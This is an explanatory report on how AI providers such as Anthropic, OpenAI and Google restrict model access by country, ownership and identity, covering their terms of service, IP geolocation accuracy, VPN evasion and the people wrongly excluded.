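# Refusing AI Service by Political Jurisdiction: Providers' Terms, Geoblocking and Boycotts

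## What does it mean to refuse service by jurisdiction?

Refusing service by jurisdiction means turning customers away because of their tie to a place with its own government. The place is usually a country, but it can also be a bloc such as the European Union, a state or province, or in principle a single city. The practice is older than the AI industry. Streaming companies withhold films from countries where they do not hold the rights, and online betting firms take customers only from places where they may lawfully operate.

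Companies that sell access to AI models also limit where people may use them. They write these limits into the terms of service that users accept and attach a list of supported countries and territories. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, excludes any country missing from its supported list and publishes no separate list of excluded places.

Providers have mostly justified these limits on legal or security grounds, but the same clause would also let a provider cut off a place to punish its government or press it to change a law. How well such a threat would work depends first on how people access the model.

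### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. When a provider hosts a model, it keeps the weights on computers it controls. The user sends a question over the internet, and those computers send back an answer. Individuals mostly use an app or website. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, so a bank's help desk can run on a model without the bank's customers knowing whose model it is. Large cloud companies also resell access alongside their other computing services.

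Resale makes it less obvious who controls access. Anthropic's *API overview* distinguishes between cloud services where Anthropic runs its Claude models itself, such as the one through Microsoft, and those the cloud company runs, such as Amazon Bedrock. The country limits still apply on Bedrock. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns Bedrock customers that requests for Claude models from unsupported countries may be refused with an error message.

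Every answer comes from the provider's side, so a refusal takes effect as soon as the provider stops answering. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received a government export control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026. Export controls restrict which technology may go to foreign places or foreign people, and this directive covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable models on the market. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing both models for all users, and complained that the government had forced the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that both were off for every customer by the next evening.

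An open-weight model is different because the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. The developer loses all these powers over a copy once somebody downloads it. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

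Websites that distribute models can take one down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a real barrier to casual users, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Licence terms also do little to control use after publication. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but military users allegedly used them anyway, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that this showed how little practical security a licence gives.

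A provider can enforce a jurisdictional refusal only for models it hosts. Even then, the people it refuses may be able to use a rival provider or an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### How a service works out where a user is

Geoblocking means refusing or changing an online service according to where the user appears to be. A website receives an IP address, the number to which it must send its reply. That number has no geography built into it, so the website needs a separate map to link it to a place. Huston (2025), in *Where are you?*, contrasts this with a traditional telephone number, whose country and area codes gave its location.

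Specialist companies compile these maps. They start from the regional registries, which allocate blocks of addresses to network operators and record a country for each holder. That country is where the holder is based, which may not be where anyone uses the block. The companies therefore add geofeeds, files in which network operators publish where they use their addresses. They also use standard network tools to time a signal's journey to an address and trace its path. A website looks up each visitor's address in the resulting database, gets back a country and perhaps a state and city, and serves the page or refuses it. Some refusals carry the web error code 451, "Unavailable for Legal Reasons". *ICLab* (2019), a study of online censorship, found 23 websites returning that code to test connections in 21 countries.

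MaxMind estimates in *Geolocation accuracy* that its widely used database identifies the correct country for an IP address 99.8% of the time. For US addresses, it estimates only about 80% accuracy for the state and 66% for the city, and it counts a city as correct if the address lies within 50 km.

Independent testing supports the country figure. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four databases, including MaxMind's free version, against 37,302 observations from known positions in 175 countries. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. The median distance error was 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, against 3 to 16 km on fixed lines, because mobile operators share addresses among subscribers spread over a wide area. An error of 200 km rarely changes the country, but it can easily put a user in the wrong US state.

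A virtual private network (VPN) defeats the lookup by relaying a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the website receives only the server's address.

Even with better databases, the "location" of an IP address would be ambiguous. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) records that engineers at a meeting of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, could name several things it might mean. It might be where the user is, where the traffic leaves the network, where the equipment stands, or which regulator has authority. A provider that wants to refuse a jurisdiction has to decide which kind of tie to that jurisdiction matters, and physical presence is only one candidate.

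### Four tests

A provider can tie a user to a jurisdiction by where they are, where they live, where they hold citizenship or who owns their company.

The most common test is where the customer is. Anthropic has described its Claude app as available only to customers "physically located" in a supported region. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that people who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in when they travel to an unsupported one.

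Residence is harder to observe, so firms tend to rely on indirect evidence. OpenAI blocks users whose payment method comes from a country not on its supported list. In an AWS help forum post titled *Amazon Bedrock models access revoked all of a sudden*, a customer described losing access to Claude and Meta's Llama models overnight, and support staff attributed this to the customer's Russian tax address. This is one person's account, but it fits the pattern.

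The June 2026 directive was based on nationality and covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic has applied an ownership test since September 2025, when *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred firms subject to control from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The ban includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

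These tests can give different answers for the same person. Take a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand and works there for a firm whose majority owner is a company in Shanghai. Suppose the provider supports New Zealand but not Russia or China. (Anthropic was already refusing companies from both of those countries before it added the ownership rule, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).)

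| Test | Relevant fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Is in New Zealand | Admitted, except on a trip to Russia or China |
| Residence | Lives in New Zealand | Admitted |
| Nationality | Is a Russian citizen | Excluded |
| Ownership | Employer's majority owner is in Shanghai | Excluded at work, admitted on a personal account |

The result in the last row is split because an ownership test applies to the firm. A colleague from New Zealand would lose the office account too, while the Russian could still use a personal subscription at home if the provider applied only the location and ownership tests.

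The answer in the nationality row depends on how the rule is written. A rule against Russians excludes this person but not the colleague. The June directive would have excluded both, since neither is American.

The directive concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everybody, including Americans, saying that it had to do so to be sure of complying. Refusing more people than the law requires, to avoid risk, is called over-compliance. A nationality test makes it more likely because an ordinary chatbot account does not establish the user's citizenship. The US law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to check citizenship.

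### Four reasons

Two firms can block the same country with the same software and mean quite different things by it. Sometimes the law orders the refusal. DeepL, a translation company, gives sanctions and export controls as its grounds in *Restricted Territories* (2025), where it lists Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and the occupied regions of Ukraine. (Sanctions are government rules that forbid dealings with named countries, organisations or people.)

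In other cases the law permits the service but makes it expensive or risky, and the firm chooses to leave rather than comply. Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues (2018), in *A Bestiary of Blocking*, studied websites that blocked visitors from the whole European Union to avoid the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, although the law did not require blocking.

A firm may also judge the users themselves to be a security risk. Anthropic mainly argued for the ownership test on this basis, saying that Chinese law can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the subsidiary is.

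Finally, a firm may refuse service as a boycott, to protest against a government's conduct or press the government to change it. This is awkward because most of the people who lose the service did not make the decision the firm objects to.

Real refusals tend to mix security, commercial and political reasons. Besides security, Anthropic's announcement of the ownership test mentioned the danger that Chinese firms would use Claude to train competing models, and the company's wish to see AI advance democratic interests.

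Bluesky, a social network, blocked access from Mississippi on 22 August 2025, after the US Supreme Court let the state's age-verification law take effect. In a notice quoted in Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults*, the company said its small team could not justify building the required systems while court challenges were pending, and objected that the law limited free speech.

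When a provider has mixed motives for refusing service, it helps to ask what would end the refusal. Bluesky came back on 8 December 2025, for adults only, though the law was still in force and Bluesky's objections were unchanged. It could now offer a simple check that a user was over 18, without the detailed tracking of children that the law demanded. It had also stayed open in Britain and Texas, whose online safety laws it found less burdensome. If the block had been a boycott, reopening without any change in the law would have been a defeat. The free-speech complaint was probably sincere, but the burden of compliance seems to have decided the matter.

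### An invented case

An invented example can isolate the political motive more cleanly than any real one. In this example, a US state enacts a law that a US AI provider opposes, and the provider announces that the state's residents may not use its popular chatbot until the legislature repeals the law. No court or agency has ordered the refusal, the provider could obey the law at modest cost, and it does not regard the residents as dangerous, so its only reason for refusing is to put pressure on the legislature.

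The announcement uses a residence test, but the provider's cheapest tool is an IP lookup, which tests location. Residents would regain access when they left the state, and visitors would lose it when they entered. On MaxMind's 80% estimate, if the state had five million users, about a million of them would appear to be elsewhere and would keep their access. Some people in neighbouring states would be blocked because of a law their own legislature never passed. The provider could identify residents more accurately among paying subscribers, because it has their billing addresses.

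The provider could aim the same announcement at a country, where the lookup is far more reliable, or at a bloc, by listing its member countries. Smaller areas are harder to target, though DeepL's list shows that firms do try to exclude areas within a country, such as Crimea. A provider angry at a city council could use a database that locates users correctly about two times in three, but only to within 50 km, an area that includes suburbs whose residents can't vote in the city. To target only the city, it would need billing addresses or satellite positioning from users' phones, which Huston says is accurate to about five metres under a clear sky.

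## What do AI providers' terms already say about where and by whom their models may be used?

A provider that wanted to carry out such an announcement would start with its own contract. The large US providers already have terms that leave them almost free to decide who may use their models and where.

### Anthropic's terms

Individual users of the Claude app agree to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), while developers who use the API accept separate commercial terms. Section 3 of the consumer terms allows customers to use the service only if they comply with several other documents, including the Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries and regions Anthropic serves. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, meaning that a clause in a contract makes a separate document binding as though its text were part of the contract. Anthropic uses that phrase about the regional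 policy in its terms for schools.

Section 3 describes the policy as covering the places Anthropic "currently" supports. That word seems to bind customers to the list as it stands on the day they log in, so Anthropic can drop a country by editing the list without changing the rest of the contract.

A separate clause bars customers from providing access to countries under a US embargo or to anyone on the US government's lists of restricted parties. This clause would keep the contract in line with sanctions law even without the regional list, so Anthropic can make that list stricter than the law requires.

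Section 12 allows Anthropic to "modify, suspend, or discontinue the Services", or one customer's access to them, at any time and without notice, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. Anthropic says it will try to give reasonable warning before it stops offering a service, except in urgent situations such as a legal demand or a security problem. Another clause covers customers who break the rules, and it requires only that Anthropic believe a breach has happened.

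If Anthropic ends a subscription for a reason other than a breach, it refunds the unused part, at least to people who subscribed through its website (app stores apply their own refund terms). Someone cut off for connecting from an unsupported country would get nothing back, because that is a breach of section 3. Customers also agree that any breach of section 3 causes irreparable harm, and they waive their right to oppose an injunction against them. Anthropic seems unlikely to go to court over one chatbot account, since it can simply switch the account off.

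Anthropic's terms leave customers who feel wronged with little to sue for. They exclude almost every kind of damages and cap the company's total liability at $100 or the customer's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $120, however much the loss of access had cost. The terms also exclude any liability for suspending or discontinuing the service. Disputes go to courts in San Francisco under California law, and customers waive claims under the laws of other places. The terms state that some jurisdictions do not allow all of these exclusions, and consumer law in parts of the world overrides them.

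Anthropic can also change the terms at its discretion. Customers who do not agree to a new version must stop using Claude, and continued use after it is posted counts as agreement. Anthropic offers email alerts about changes to the Supported Regions Policy and its main commercial documents.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, applies even to people who reach Claude through a cloud company, a reseller or an app that somebody else built. It also allows Anthropic to suspend users whom it merely suspects of a violation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared this with the version of September 2025, under which Anthropic acted if it "learned" of one. The new wording doesn't by itself make a regional refusal any easier, because the Usage Policy is about what people do with Claude, while the regional policy is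 about who and where they are.

### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI's help pages list only the places it supports. In mid-2026 the API list had 188 entries. OpenAI therefore never has to name a country it refuses or give a reason, and it could drop a country by deleting its entry.

OpenAI warns that "accessing or offering access to" its services outside the places it lists as supported may lead to a block or suspension. The words "offering access to" extend the rule to people who are themselves in a supported country. For example, a developer in Berlin whose travel app runs on an OpenAI model could lose the account because the app has users in Minsk. The developer in effect has to enforce OpenAI's list by keeping out users in Belarus. OpenAI applies the same wording to ChatGPT.

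Google's terms for developers who use its Gemini models are similar. Developers may use the API only in listed regions, and may offer products built on it only to users in those regions. Google also places extra conditions on some regions it serves. Developers with users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom must use the paid version of the API, which comes with stricter promises about data.

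Google's commitment on notice goes slightly further than Anthropic's. In the May 2024 version of its general terms, Google promises reasonable advance notice when it stops offering a service and a chance for users to export their content, except in the same kinds of emergency. The terms also list the grounds for suspending an individual account, such as a serious or repeated breach or a legal requirement, and disagreement with the user's government is not one of them. But this protects the individual account holder and not the country, since Google keeps the right to stop offering a service altogether.

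### How the rules tightened

OpenAI had never listed China as a supported country, but many Chinese developers used its API through VPNs and intermediaries. In June 2024 the company emailed developers to say that from 9 July it would take further steps to block API traffic from places not on its list. Chinese companies including Alibaba and Baidu quickly offered to move the affected developers to their own models. Some business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, which had its own arrangement with OpenAI, since a provider's list binds its partners only as far as their contracts require.

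In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a rule restricting access based on a company's ownership. Anthropic said companies from excluded places kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Blocking by location did not stop a Chinese company with an office in Singapore, for example. The rule was the first of its kind from a major US AI company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

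Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* cites an executive who told the Financial Times that the ownership rule could cut revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and accepted that rivals might pick up the business.

Anthropic justified the rule mainly on security grounds, but its announcement was also political. The company repeated its call for strong export controls and for energy projects on US soil, and argued that responsible AI companies should make sure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests". It was therefore lobbying the American government. It set no conditions for the Chinese government to meet, and no reform in Beijing would restore access under the rule. Judged by what would end the refusal, the ownership rule does not look like a boycott of China.

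Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced new versions of the company's policies, effective 12 November, and said that most of the changes clarified existing rules. Russian media nonetheless reported a new ban. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of the country list and found them identical. Meduza summarised the rules as excluding people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) adds that companies headquartered in an unsupported region are also excluded.

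An employee of a Shanghai-owned firm could keep a personal account at home, as in the previous section's example, because the ownership test applies only to the firm. It is less clear whether employees of a company registered in an unsupported region could do the same, because the terms, as Meduza summarizes them, seem to exclude the employees as well as the firm's accounts.

The two outlets also describe the owners differently. Meduza refers to owners "from" unsupported regions, while EconoTimes refers to owners "there". Suppose a Russian founder moved to Berlin in 2022 and owns all of a German software company. The company may use Claude if the rule depends on where the owner lives, but not if it depends on where the owner comes from, which would in effect make it a nationality test. None of the three categories mentions citizenship, although Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were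 banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after showing Russian documents.

The restrictions cover the Claude app, the programming tool Claude Code, the API, and Claude models sold through cloud platforms and resellers, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). The Russian newspaper also reports that, before listing its shares, Anthropic wanted to clear its revenue of customers who broke the regional rules. Meduza and EconoTimes covered the same update but mention no such motive, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

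OpenAI instead targeted the intermediaries, called model routers or AI gateways, that pass their customers' requests on to one of many models. These services hide a user's location from OpenAI as a VPN would, so someone in an unsupported country can use its models without a VPN.

Since 20 November 2026, the operator of such a service has needed OpenAI's review and approval, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports. An app that only uses an OpenAI model for its own features, like the Berlin travel app, does not need approval but must still follow OpenAI's other policies. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site about what the rule means for China's many resellers, reports that approved gateways must keep up safeguards consistent with OpenAI's, investigate suspected violations, and cooperate so that a user banned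 from one service cannot move to another.

In the resale trade Huxiu describes, some resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. In one audit, nearly 46% of identity tests failed to confirm which model was answering. One platform, b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, had attracted more than two million users with blockchain logins and anonymous payment. Huxiu expects b.ai either to change drastically or to drop OpenAI's models, since it can hardly investigate customers it cannot identify.

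Huxiu also suggests that OpenAI chose to license the resellers instead of shutting them out because they bring in customers it has trouble reaching and can help it spot attempts to copy its models. That is the writer's theory, and OpenAI publicly justifies the rule on safety grounds. The approval rule, as reported, doesn't mention any country. But a provider could require resellers to screen customers by country as a condition of approval, which would close much of the gap that gateways leave in a geoblock.

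### What the lists follow

OpenAI's list of places where its API is available includes every United Nations member state except Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. It also includes Taiwan, Palestine and the Holy See, but not Hong Kong. It lists Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the regions under Russian occupation.

US law explains only part of this. The United States has long embargoed Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and it embargoed Syria until the middle of 2025. It has no general embargo on China, where many US firms sell software. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes to the Commerce Department, came years after the lists and did not single out China. Chinese law is also an obstacle. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public, and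 a US provider could reasonably decide that it would never get permission. That would be a reason not to launch an app in China, but it does not obviously explain refusing a Chinese-owned company in Singapore.

Regime type explains the exclusions less well, because OpenAI serves many authoritarian countries. They include Afghanistan, which the Taliban govern, and Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. OpenAI also serves Eritrea, Turkmenistan and Saudi Arabia, none of which holds competitive national elections, and Vietnam and Laos, which are one-party communist states like China.

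The omissions most closely match US foreign policy. Commerce Department rules dating from 2021 list six "foreign adversaries": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan government of Nicolás Maduro. All six are among the eight omissions. The other two are Belarus, which let Russia use its territory to invade Ukraine, and Syria. The Decoder likewise described Anthropic's ownership rule as applying to countries that the United States classes as adversaries. A provider can justify the omissions as a measure of risk, since these are the governments it would most expect to steal or misuse its models, but its view of where the risk lies largely follows the US government's.

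Anthropic also excludes Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, according to *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. All three have had recent civil wars, and the United States has sanctions on powerful groups in each, so a cautious company might well decide that the few customers there are not worth the trouble. OpenAI serves these three countries under the same US law, so Anthropic chose to refuse people it could apparently have served.

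Gaps in availability have also occurred outside authoritarian countries. Anthropic did not open its Claude app to the European Union until May 2024, well after the app's US launch.

### Licences for downloadable models

Developers of open-weight models also exclude places, though quite different ones. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with a use policy that withholds the licence from individuals domiciled in the European Union and from companies with their principal place of business there. The clause first appeared with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. It applies only to multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, but that includes every Llama 4 model. It exempts the end users of products that contain the model, so a French shopper may chat with an American company's assistant that runs on Llama 4.

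Tencent, the Chinese internet company, goes further. Its licence for Hunyuan-A13B, a language model released in June 2025, forbids using the model or its output in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. This restriction depends on where the use takes place, whereas Meta's depends on where the user lives. An engineer from Seoul could lawfully run Tencent's model on a trip to Japan, but an engineer from Paris on the same trip would still have no licence for Llama 4.

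These are democracies and US allies, and all have demanding regulation. Meta had said in July 2024 that it would hold back multimodal models from the European Union because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. The decision looks partly like a protest, since Meta was campaigning against parts of EU technology law at the time, but a company that fears a fine also has an ordinary commercial reason to stay away. Tencent's licence gives no reason for its exclusions, but all three of the places it excludes have strict data protection laws, which may be why.

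These clauses are as hard to enforce on downloaded copies as any other licence term, and they mostly affect companies with lawyers. But they help the developer argue to a regulator that it never offered the model in the excluded jurisdictions.

### What a provider could do tomorrow

A provider with Anthropic's consumer terms and OpenAI's list of supported countries could refuse service to a country by deleting its name from the list. Customers there would immediately lose the right to use the service, and the provider could close their accounts without notice. Under the contract, it would owe website subscribers only a refund for the rest of the month. It would not need to publish a reason, and the reason could be purely political, because the contract does not limit the grounds for changing the list.

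The provider could refuse service to many people beyond the country's residents. By copying the ownership rule, it could refuse companies headquartered in that country, along with their foreign subsidiaries and employees. By using the words "offering access", it could require every developer who builds on its models to refuse the same people. A bank in a third country whose help desk ran on the model would have to stop serving customers in the excluded country or find another model. Few of the bank's customers would know which AI company had made the decision.

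The same method would work for part of a country. OpenAI lists the United States as a single entry, but it could remove one state with little drafting. As with Ukraine, it would add "with certain exceptions" after the country's name and explain the exception on another page.

Anthropic's right to suspend without notice is subject to any separate agreement with the customer, so a large company with a negotiated contract might be able to insist on notice or compensation. Most individuals have only the standard terms. A resident of the excluded state who kept using the chatbot through a VPN would breach those terms and could lose the account without a refund.

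## How do providers enforce these limits, and whom do they wrongly exclude?

A provider can close a VPN user's account only if it finds out where the user really is. It has to infer this from data that the account generates in normal use or that the provider requests. Providers publish little about how they weigh this data. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation, from fraud to breaches of the regional policy.

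### What an account gives away

Locating customers by IP address gives the wrong country less than 1% of the time, but Nabi and colleagues traced the errors to particular blocks of addresses. For example, two databases placed Fijian satellite connections in the United States, and two placed Turks and Caicos connections in Jamaica. A provider that stopped serving Jamaica could cut off a whole group of Turks and Caicos customers until the entry was corrected.

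The choice of database matters too. *WHEREIS* (2026) examined IP address blocks used outside the world region where their holders had registered them. IPinfo's database detected 65% to 92% of these, depending on the registry, and DB-IP's detected 7% to 38%.

A provider can block every address it knows belongs to a VPN. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a study of online age checks, points out that employees commonly use VPNs to reach their employer's systems, so such a block would also exclude office staff working from home.

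A phone number comes closest to measuring residence, because people mostly get one where they live. Chatbot companies have often asked new users for a number and sent it a confirmation code. The country code shows where the number was issued, but the user may have moved since. Russia and Kazakhstan have long shared the country code +7, so a provider that refused every +7 number would also exclude users in Kazakhstan, which OpenAI serves. Within the United States, the area code is a poor guide to residence because people keep their mobile numbers when they move to another state.

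A payment card also suggests where a customer lives, because its opening digits identify the issuing bank, whose country is usually the customer's. Emigrants who keep a card from home therefore appear to still live there. The check also misses people it is meant to catch. Free users provide no card. Visa and Mastercard cut Russian-issued cards off from foreign merchants in March 2022, so a Russian resident who pays for an American service is probably using a payment method that looks foreign. When users in Russia began reporting closed Claude accounts on 1 October 2026, one said they had paid $200 a month for more than a year, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service, so payment checks had evidently not stopped that customer.

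Anthropic has also monitored the time zone set on users' computers, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. The time zone hints at a user's location, but it is only a setting. All of China uses the same time as Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, so the hour alone can't distinguish Beijing from Perth. Many devices also record a named zone, such as Shanghai's, which narrows it down. The setting is more useful as a cross-check. If an account has a Californian IP address and a clock on Moscow time, the user may well be behind a VPN, or may be visiting Los Angeles from Istanbul, which shares Moscow's time. The clock is nearly useless for identifying a single US state, because Central Time alone covers all or part of twenty states.

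### Company records and identity documents

The ownership test depends on company records. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, none of which identifies an owner. Anthropic has to find the owners itself, but many registers list only directors, or list a holding company whose own owners appear in another country's register.

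Even with complete records, providers must decide how to count indirect ownership. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore company, which owns 60% of a firm in Berlin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company 36% of the Berlin firm, which is below Anthropic's 50% threshold. But the Shanghai company controls the Singapore company, which controls the Berlin firm. Anthropic's rule covers firms subject to control from excluded regions, so it probably excludes the Berlin firm, but a screening tool that only multiplied percentages would let it in.

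People whom Anthropic selects for a check must show an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, collects both. The selfie shows that the person holding the phone is the one pictured on the document, but has no bearing on any of the four tests. A passport proves nationality but is weak evidence of where somebody lives, while a driving licence is decent evidence of residence but often shows nothing about citizenship. Anthropic accepts either, so what it learns from the check depends on which one a person shows.

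### Did Anthropic write the identity clause to let Americans back in?

In June 2026 Anthropic added a clause to its privacy policy allowing it to ask users to verify their age or identity. Techzine, a technology news site, suggested that the motive might be to bring back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for Americans who proved their citizenship. Anthropic had just switched off both models for everyone to comply with the order against foreign nationals.

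The dates make this very unlikely. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* gives the new policy's publication date as 8 June, as does PPC Land, a marketing news site. That was the day before Anthropic released the two models and four days before the order arrived, so Anthropic would have had to foresee the order before the public had used either model. The policy took effect on 8 July, after the dispute was over. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on 30 June and Anthropic had restored access on 1 July, according to a notice to Claude that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

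Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* traces the checks back further, to a December 2025 plan to find users under 18 and the choice of Persona in April. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, denied any link between the checks and the two models. A company's denial is weak evidence on its own, but this one fits the chronology.

The clause would also have been a poor way to enforce the order, because it covered only consumer accounts while the order applied to business customers too. Gizmodo notes that most states' driving licences don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. Only about half of Americans hold a passport. Still, people had reason to worry about the clause, because a provider with a system for collecting passports can apply a nationality test if a government orders one, whatever it built the system for.

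### Accounts closed after a Russian passport

In October 2026 Meduza reported that Claude users had lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who used Claude for work and personal projects. Anthropic had charged this customer for a subscription two days earlier and did not explain the closure. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. The user in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, which referred to "a large number of signals" but did not identify the violation. Another user appealed unsuccessfully but could still export old chats.

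Claude is available in all three countries, and the published policy has no nationality test. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza's report appeared. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) cautioned the next day that nobody had independently verified the letter's authenticity or that nationality caused the closures.

Chinese passport holders had mixed results in identity checks, which is hard to reconcile with a simple ban on citizens of excluded countries. Some passed and kept their accounts, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user who passed on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November. By that date Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed.

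Reviewers may treat the passport as evidence of residence. Meduza reports that the bans reached people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere, and the subscriber in New Zealand was neither a permanent resident nor a citizen there. A rule that required proof of settled residence would treat many students and temporary workers abroad as residents of their home countries.

The account's history might also be the problem. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban after verification. Somebody who signed up in Moscow and later moved to a country Anthropic serves would fall under that rule. They could also be excluded because of their employer, since Anthropic's rules cover staff of Russian companies wherever they work. Meduza's October report does not name the users' employers.

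The users who are checked aren't a random sample, either. When the checks began in April, an Anthropic spokesperson said they applied to a small number of cases showing signs of fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). If so, these users were already under suspicion, and their passports may have added little to it. People who pass a check also have less reason to post about it, so we can't tell from the complaints how often a Russian passport leads to a closure.

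The residence explanation seems to fit the reported details best, but only Anthropic could confirm it. The result for the subscriber in New Zealand was the same as under a nationality test. A wrongly excluded user can fill in an appeal form, but Anthropic has warned that replies are slower than usual.

### Chinese firms that kept their access

Large companies in China were still using Claude while some individuals in supported countries were losing their accounts. In mid-2026 the Financial Times, as summarised by the Free Press Journal, reported several ways the companies got access. Ant, the Chinese payments group, gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, TikTok's creator, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they reached through VPNs. Other firms used cloud platforms, including Microsoft's, through foreign subsidiaries, or used "transfer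 stations", which relay requests through Claude accounts held abroad. These practices breached Anthropic's terms but reportedly broke neither US nor Chinese law.

Which checks fail depends on how the customer gets access. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent can have a Singaporean address, phone number and bank, so only a search of its ownership would reveal the parent. A personal subscription has no company to search. When a customer uses Anthropic's models through a cloud platform, the platform knows the customer better than Anthropic does. Anthropic sees a relay's own account instead of the person asking the question.

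Anthropic told the Financial Times that its detection systems kept evolving and that it worked with partners to find and ban such accounts. It called itself the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Identity checks make evasion harder. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, reports that a co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code soon after Anthropic announced the checks, though the founder could not be sure of the cause. Still, a company with an overseas subsidiary and money to spend has more ways round a block than a student with one passport and one account.

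### Blocking a state of three million

A US state is much harder to isolate than a country. MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy* explains that country lookups work well partly because an internet provider usually serves a single country, but it may serve dozens of states. MaxMind's own estimate of its accuracy falls to about 80% for states, and IPinfo, a competitor, stresses that MaxMind does not guarantee its accuracy. Nabi and colleagues did not test US states, but they found that between 8% and 22% of observations in the Americas were off by more than 100 km, depending on the database. Worldwide, 51% of their observations fell outside the margin of error that MaxMind publishes with each location.

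Suppose a provider wants to block a state of three million people whose neighbouring states have ten million, and it correctly decides whether someone is in the state for 95% of people on each side of the border, much better than 80%. It would fail to block 150,000 residents (5% of three million) and wrongly exclude 500,000 neighbours (5% of ten million). The table treats everyone as a user; if only a third of people used the chatbot, each count would fall by two-thirds and the percentages would stay the same.

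| | 95% accurate | 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents blocked | 2,850,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Residents missed | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Neighbours wrongly blocked | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Neighbours as a share of all those blocked | 15% | 45% |

The 80% column probably overstates how many neighbours lose access. MaxMind's figure measures how often a lookup picks the right state out of fifty, and a wrong lookup may place a neighbour in a third state that the provider still serves. If a quarter of the misplaced neighbours were placed in the blocked state, 500,000 would lose access instead of two million.

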